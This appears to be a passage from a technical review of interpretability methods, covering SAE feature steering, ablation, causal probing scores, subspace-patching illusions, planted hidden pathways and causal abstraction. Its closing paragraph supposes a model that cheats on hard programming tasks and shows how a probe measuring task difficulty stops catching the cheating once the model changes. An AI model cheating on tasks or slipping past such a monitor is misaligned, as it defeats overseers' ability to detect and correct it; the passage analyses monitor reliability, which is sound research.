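In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It was most active on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added its decoder direction to the model's activations at several strengths while asking the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. Those strengths can be compared with the average length of the activations on the test prompts, which was about 1,577.

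| Strength of the push | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as its name suggests. Amplifying it removed them, although the name suggests that amplification would produce more disclaimers or at least preserve them. At +500 the model wrote instead about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Some of this change was due to the text breaking down, since only 12 of 96 replies at that strength were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

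The effect was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B. Moderately suppressing it reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in the voice of a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Almost 89% of the replies produced under this suppression were intact. From the feature's name, one would expect the fall in disclaimers but not the shift to "we".

These cases show that a feature's label can fail to predict its effect, but not how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other clear case. They caution against concluding that such cases are rare, because pushes strong enough to change Qwen's style had already made its text repetitive, and the screening rule would have missed even the disclaimer feature. They also based the labels on their own sample of model replies, so a label based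 on a wider range of text might have covered the contemplative style too.

### Removing features that detect one word

A single-token feature is active on one word and its variants, so its meaning is less open to dispute. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such features at 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. They chose features whose decoder direction closely matched the vector a model uses to represent one input token. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in the token's logit, the model's raw score for predicting that token next.

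At 178 of the 208 layers, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar activation. The Gemma models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so removing a direction aligned with a token's vector tends to lower that token's score almost automatically. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the test with controls that were similarly aligned with token vectors, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

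A significant effect can still be small. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of layers and 0.262 in the last. These changes multiply the token's odds by about 0.98 and 0.77. Cho and colleagues also report that early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late removals did. But in a 26-layer model, about 22 layers follow a layer in the first quarter and about 3 follow one in the last, so the totals could differ by this much even if the damage to each later layer were the same.

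The results also varied with the SAE. In the table, a layer "affects later layers" if removing its single-token features significantly changed the token's score at one or more later layers. "Token keeps its rank" is the share of features whose removal left the token's rank at the same layer within about twice its original value.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect on the output | Layers that affect later layers | Token keeps its rank |
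| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

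A token that keeps its rank probably has other support in the same activation. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are more redundant than those from the other families. But the experiments use LlamaScope only with Llama-based models and the other families only with Gemma models, so the base model is a confounder. The two rows for Gemma-3-1B are better evidence that the choice of SAE matters, because the model is the same and the share that keeps its rank differs by over 20 points.

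Calling a feature "necessary" may also overstate these results, because a model may still give the right answer after the feature is removed. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some SAE features were strongly selective for a particular name. Ablating one reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, which averaged 3.73 logits, by about 0.7. Yet after Munigety ablated 15 such features together, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. The more selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). With unfamiliar names or wording, features could keep the same pattern of activity but have much weaker effects, so checking that a feature still detects its concept doesn't show that it still has the same effect.

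### Describing features by their effects

Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" are predictable from these two descriptions together, but not from either alone.

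Two methods produced output descriptions. One multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output projection and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature and lists the words whose scores change most. To test a description, a language model was asked to pick out the text produced by steering with the feature from two sets produced with other features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating text (input-based descriptions) succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the output descriptions. The input-based descriptions beat chance, so they carry some information about a feature's effects. They were also better than the output descriptions at predicting which new texts would activate a feature, and combining both kinds gave the best results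 overall.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study features using the weights alone. They use the output projection to find the words a feature promotes. They also pass the feature's decoder direction through the weights of the next attention layer to predict how it changes where that layer attends. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promote a coherent group of words, though this share depends on the thresholds they chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, early-layer features mostly match input words, and late-layer features match output words.

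Liu and Deng tested both kinds of prediction by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent group of words changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Removing a feature that the weights linked to attention changed the predicted attention pattern many times more than removing a comparison feature did. But the weights give only direct effects on the output or the next layer, so an early feature that acts through several layers could have an effect this method doesn't predict.

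Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use an intervention to choose features for steering. They first list the words that a feature's decoder direction promotes according to the output projection. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the top-ranked word on the list becomes.

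A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made it repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. In samples of 100 features per layer, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network and output scores mainly in the last third, and few features scored highly on both.

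SAE features had done badly on the AxBench steering test, but they did better when Arad and colleagues kept only those with an output score of at least 0.1. The average score rose from 0.191 in the original benchmark to 0.546 out of 2 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filter explains only part of this improvement, because their own steering procedure scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also appears to leave out concepts that have no high-scoring feature, which would make the remaining set easier.

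Guo and colleagues instead select features by gradient, which they compute with one backward pass through the network. In four models, the gradient predicted the correct sign for 91% to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. A linear probe did so for only 17% to 35%, partly because it read only the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted zero effect for features active only at earlier positions, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In every model and task, features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation or probe weight. The gradient is therefore a good way to find influential features, but this doesn't show that they have the effects their names suggest. The gradient was usually a poor guide to the effects of pushes five times as strong as a feature's highest activation.

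Steering with some features does have the effect their names suggest. In the best-known example, Anthropic's 2024 demonstration Golden Gate Claude, amplifying a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found another example in Llama-3.1-8B, a feature labelled as an encyclopedic description of AI capabilities. When they suppressed it, the share of replies to introspective questions that used the associated vocabulary fell from 97% to 40%. When they amplified it, that vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of replies about recipes, car engines and flat tyres, which otherwise never contained it, and most of the text remained coherent. In both cases the feature promotes the subject it detects, so a name based on the inputs that activate it also describes its effect on the output.

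## What interventions on a network establish, and how they mislead

If amplifying a feature changes a model's output, the edit has had an effect. It may still not have changed the property in the feature's name, or it may have changed other things too. The same problem arises with coarse variables in medicine, such as total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's percentage risk of heart disease is

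risk = 10 + 0.1 × (LDL − 130) − 0.1 × (HDL − 50).

With LDL at 130 and HDL at 50, the total is 180 and the risk is 10%. One diet lowers LDL by 20, and another lowers HDL by 20. Both set the total to 160, but the first lowers the risk to 8% and the second raises it to 12%. P(heart disease | do(total = 160)) therefore has no single value.

Causal feature learning rules out total cholesterol as a causal variable, because it groups states together only if they have the same effect, and states with the same total cholesterol can have different effects. It also requires an intervention on the cause C to leave S, the merely predictive differences, unchanged. This requirement matters most when a researcher doesn't yet know which differences are merely predictive, because they could otherwise attribute to C the effect of something that changed along with it.

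Edits to activations are ambiguous in the same way. A linear probe reduces the 768 numbers in one of BERT's activations to a single score, so fixing the score still leaves 767 directions free. Countless different edits could therefore make an activation represent a plural subject, and they may affect the output differently. Researchers need to check that an edit is complete (it changed the target property) and selective (it left other properties unchanged).

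### Scoring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned these two requirements into scores. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hid the verb, and had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks". They then edited BERT's activations to change whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. These edits should have left the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") unchanged.

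Separate classifiers, called validation probes, read both properties before and after each edit. Canby and colleagues trained these probes on different sentences from the ones they used to design the edits, and made the two properties independent in those sentences so that a probe for one couldn't rely on the other. The scores are

completeness = 1 − d(reading of the target property, intended reading)

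selectivity = 1 − d(reading of the other property after, reading before) / largest possible d.

For a property with two values, the distance d is the difference in probability. If an edit should make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is about 0.63. (Hewitt and Liang instead used "selectivity" to mean a probe's advantage over random labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing can't score well just by being perfectly selective.

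These are the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
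| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored well on both completeness and selectivity at every layer, and stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A researcher who tested methods only at the last layer could therefore choose a poor one for the middle layers.

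Elazar and colleagues used INLP, a method of repeated deletion, to test whether BERT relies on grammatical information. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation across their decision boundaries instead of deleting the information they detect. Canby and colleagues suggest that the large difference in completeness arises because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes weren't trained on activations with number deleted, so their outputs on those activations may be unreliable. The low scores for removal are thus partly a measurement problem, but they also show that "remove grammatical number" isn't a well-defined instruction.

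Completeness is measured with a validation probe, so a complete edit has changed what a classifier can read, but not necessarily what the later layers use. Canby and colleagues therefore also measured BERT's choice of verb. More complete edits generally damaged it more, and AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for a newer method, HDMI, which was also more reliable than the other methods tested in all but one set of tests.

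### Side effects on other concepts

A single unrelated noun is a lenient test of selectivity. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tracked four concepts at once: voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. One would therefore expect steering with a feature to affect only its own concept.

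To test this, they chose the feature with the most influence on each concept, according to its gradient, and set it to five times its highest activation. They used probes at the last layer to measure how far the log-odds of every concept moved. The selectivity score is the change in the target concept divided by the summed changes in all unrelated ones. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33. If there are eight unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "science", a score of 0.3 means that the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended effect.

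Some features scored much better, above 1, so selective steering is possible for some concepts. The strength of the steering may also have caused some of the side effects. But the scores contradict the expectation set by the observational measures, which had rated the features as well separated.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.93), which they take as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces. They rightly conclude that separate subspaces don't guarantee separate effects on the output. But additive effects are weak evidence of separate subspaces. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of steering with any two features will add, even if both features point in the same direction.

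### Backups that hide a cause

An ablation can leave the output unchanged even if it removes a genuine cause, because another component may take over. Suppose a network's output is a + b, where

b = max(0, 1 − a).

In an ordinary run, component *a* is 1 and component *b* is 0, so *a* produces the whole output. If a researcher removes *a*, then *b* rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Removing *b* alone also leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the output to zero.

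A probe could find a redundant copy in ordinary runs because the copy is always active, but passive recording would not reveal a backup like b, which stays at zero until something disables a. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues that found such backups in large language models. Ablation underestimated the importance of some components in those models because later components compensated.

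One remedy is to hold b at its ordinary value of 0 while removing a. The output then falls to zero, which correctly shows that a produces it in ordinary runs. But the network never reaches a = 0 and b = 0 together on its own, so the test depends on a state the researcher created.

### States the network never produces

Such states are common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching produces them even if both activations are ordinary. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which both lie on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside almost any region except a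 box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

They examined three interventions in language models: patching along a mean difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a patch to produce a desired change in output. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other.

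If an intervention puts the network in an unusual state, this is harmless when the state differs from ordinary ones only in directions that don't affect the later layers. It is misleading when the state activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a computation that doesn't happen in ordinary runs. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway the edit uses, but an edit that works through a hidden pathway isn't evidence of how the network normally produces that output.

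### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed a small network in which this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then combines them:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The number h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The number h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. In a run with x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and in a run with x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should.

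Patching along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ has the same effect. The patch replaces the first run's average of h₁ and h₂, 0.5, with the second run's, 2.5, by raising both numbers by 2. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Variation in h₁, which does not affect the output, has activated h₂. The researcher sees exactly the expected answer and may conclude that this direction carries the input to the output.

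Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like those Munigety studied, in which John gives something away and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The model's choice of "Mary" depends partly on a signal about which name came first. They used DAS to find two directions that would transfer this signal, one at a feed-forward (MLP) layer and one in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. A value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

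| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. They conclude that the patch created a signal rather than finding one. The layer may instead carry the signal in two parts that cancel, which the patch separated. They consider this implausible because the same pair of parts would have to exist in a great many layers.

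In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next weights ignore, so a good direction can easily include an inactive part. They call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". As evidence, they apply the test to h₃ in the small network, the direction everyone considers correct. After they remove the part that can't affect the output, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

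That figure depends on whether we rescale the remaining part of h₃, which is shorter than the length of 1 that patching along a direction requires. If we rescale it, the patched output is 5 again, contrary to a footnote in the reply, but the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the small example are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates can exchange the roles of the directions.

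Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 evidence. They argue that a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and that the correct name's lead can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead has halved but the model still prefers it. Makelov and colleagues argue that partial effects matter because several components may contribute to one answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they too found a strong signal in the residual stream and very little in the MLP layer. The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2 and mainly disagree about how to interpret a patch with a weak effect.

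### Planting hidden pathways

Measuring how often a patch works through the wrong pathway requires a network in which the answer is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but unusual activations could trigger them. Switching the pathways off after a successful edit showed whether the success had depended on them.

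In a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. For subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. A method that optimises for the right output will apparently use any pathway that produces it, so a high success rate doesn't identify the mechanism.

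Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones didn't expose the false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had better results when they forced each neuron in the later layers to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. For the three visible kinds of pathway, this test separated false successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable for a fourth kind, in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

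In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on out-of-range neurons. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find, however, about 30% of the remaining successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such neurons. This suggests that hidden pathways of the kinds this check can detect rarely explain ordinary patching results on these tasks. But the check detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used the fourth kind of planted pathway, so similar pathways could be common and go unnoticed.

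### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which treats an explanation of a network as a small causal model, or algorithm. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

For example, suppose a network receives four items and reports whether the statements "the first pair match" and "the second pair match" are both true or both false. One possible algorithm evaluates each statement separately, then compares the results. On the input A, A, B, C, the first statement is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". On D, E, F, F, the first statement is false. If we copy only that value into the first run, both statements are false and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its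 answer also becomes "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to individual neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates. In DAS the map is usually linear, a rotation of the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

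*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task. The result holds under conditions that are mild for a large network: there are countably many inputs, different inputs always have different activations, every answer is reachable from every layer, the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task.

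The proof works because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input has its own activation, so the map can assign that activation whatever values the algorithm would compute. The reverse map can then send each swapped combination of values to an activation that produces the required answer, because every answer is reachable from some activation. The match therefore holds by construction and is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

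Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for choosing the right name in sentences like those about Mary and John to language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, but the swaps reached 100% accuracy when the map was complex enough. For a model with 410 million parameters, the complex map was almost perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map became accurate roughly when the model learned the task. But on the task with four items, swaps for an algorithm that only copied the first item stayed near 50% accuracy, probably because the map wasn't complex enough.

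Limiting the map makes the claim more informative, much as Hewitt and Liang's controls do for probes. A linear map can't memorise an arbitrary algorithm, so its success is better evidence about the network. But the limit must itself be justified, because some networks may represent information nonlinearly. It also helps to test the map on a randomly initialised network. If it does equally well there, its success can't be evidence of what training produced.

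New inputs provide another check, if they differ enough from the training data. The complex maps succeeded on new sentences that used familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. An ordinary held-out test set would therefore have missed the problem.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should match each claim to one of Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. They use refusal as an example:

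| Level | Question about refusal | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Steering, patching or ablation over many prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The same prompt with and without the change, and a specification of what else stays fixed |

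Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, an average effect can hide changes in the responses to individual prompts. If an edit turns 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same even though 40 responses have changed.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models very hard to verify. Some counterfactual claims are easier to verify for networks than for patients, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with the same random numbers, and change one activation exactly. Comparing the two runs shows the effect of that edit. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. Many different edits could count as making that change, and they may have different effects, as the two cholesterol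 diets do.

Evidence at the right level can also fit several explanations. Patching may show that changing one component is sufficient to change the output, but changing other components might be sufficient too. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish finding a mechanism from finding *the* mechanism. To establish that a component was necessary in a particular case, researchers must specify whether backup components may take over its role when it is removed.

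They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That proportion depends on how one interprets common words such as "encodes", which some authors use only to mean that a probe can read something, so it doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

### A procedure for testing features

Causal feature learning and the checks in this section can be combined into a practical procedure:

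1. Record activations on varied inputs, and group them by the estimated probability of the behaviour, not by a classifier's yes-or-no guesses.
2. Choose several representatives from each group and copy their activations into other runs. The original algorithm tests one per group, but a few more can reveal a group whose members have different effects. Merge the groups that have the same effect.
3. Check each edit for completeness and selectivity, using probes that played no part in designing it. Compare it with random edits of the same size and with edits aimed at a different target, and check that the later layers stay within their usual range.
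4. If an edit has no effect, look for backups by removing several components together, or by holding later components at their ordinary values.
5. Repeat the tests on inputs with new words and subjects, and if possible on a retrained network.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) illustrates the later steps. Liu and Chen trained a small network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They then edited the hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the network predict the next 12 time steps on its own. Before the main tests, they fixed the criteria for success, which included comparisons with random edits and with edits towards the wrong target.

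An edit confined to four directions in the hidden state met the researchers' criteria for velocity. The procedure also met their replication rule, which required success in at least two of three newly trained networks. Edits to position failed the specificity tests. The evidence supports a claim about where one can intervene to change the predicted motion. The researchers don't claim that the network stores velocity in only those four directions, because the effect of an edit soon spread through the rest of the hidden state.

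How much of the procedure is necessary depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Evidence needed | What may remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a behaviour | Accurate predictions on new inputs, under the conditions in which the detector will operate | Whether the feature affects the behaviour |
| Changing a behaviour | Edits that produce the change on new inputs, with acceptable side effects | Whether the network normally uses the same pathway |
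| Explaining a behaviour | Complete and selective edits within the network's usual range, with checks for backups and other pathways | Whether another explanation fits equally well |

A detector can work well using a feature that doesn't cause the behaviour it detects, as long as the two stay correlated. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of hard programming tasks and 1% of easy ones, the two kinds are equally common, and a probe measures only how hard the task is. If the probe flags every hard task, it catches about 97% of the cheating but also raises many false alarms. If a later version of the model cheats on 10% of both kinds of task, the same probe catches only half of the cheating. It still measures difficulty as accurately as before, so testing only that accuracy wouldn't reveal the failure. Someone has to keep comparing the probe's warnings with actual cheating, especially after the model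 or its tasks change.
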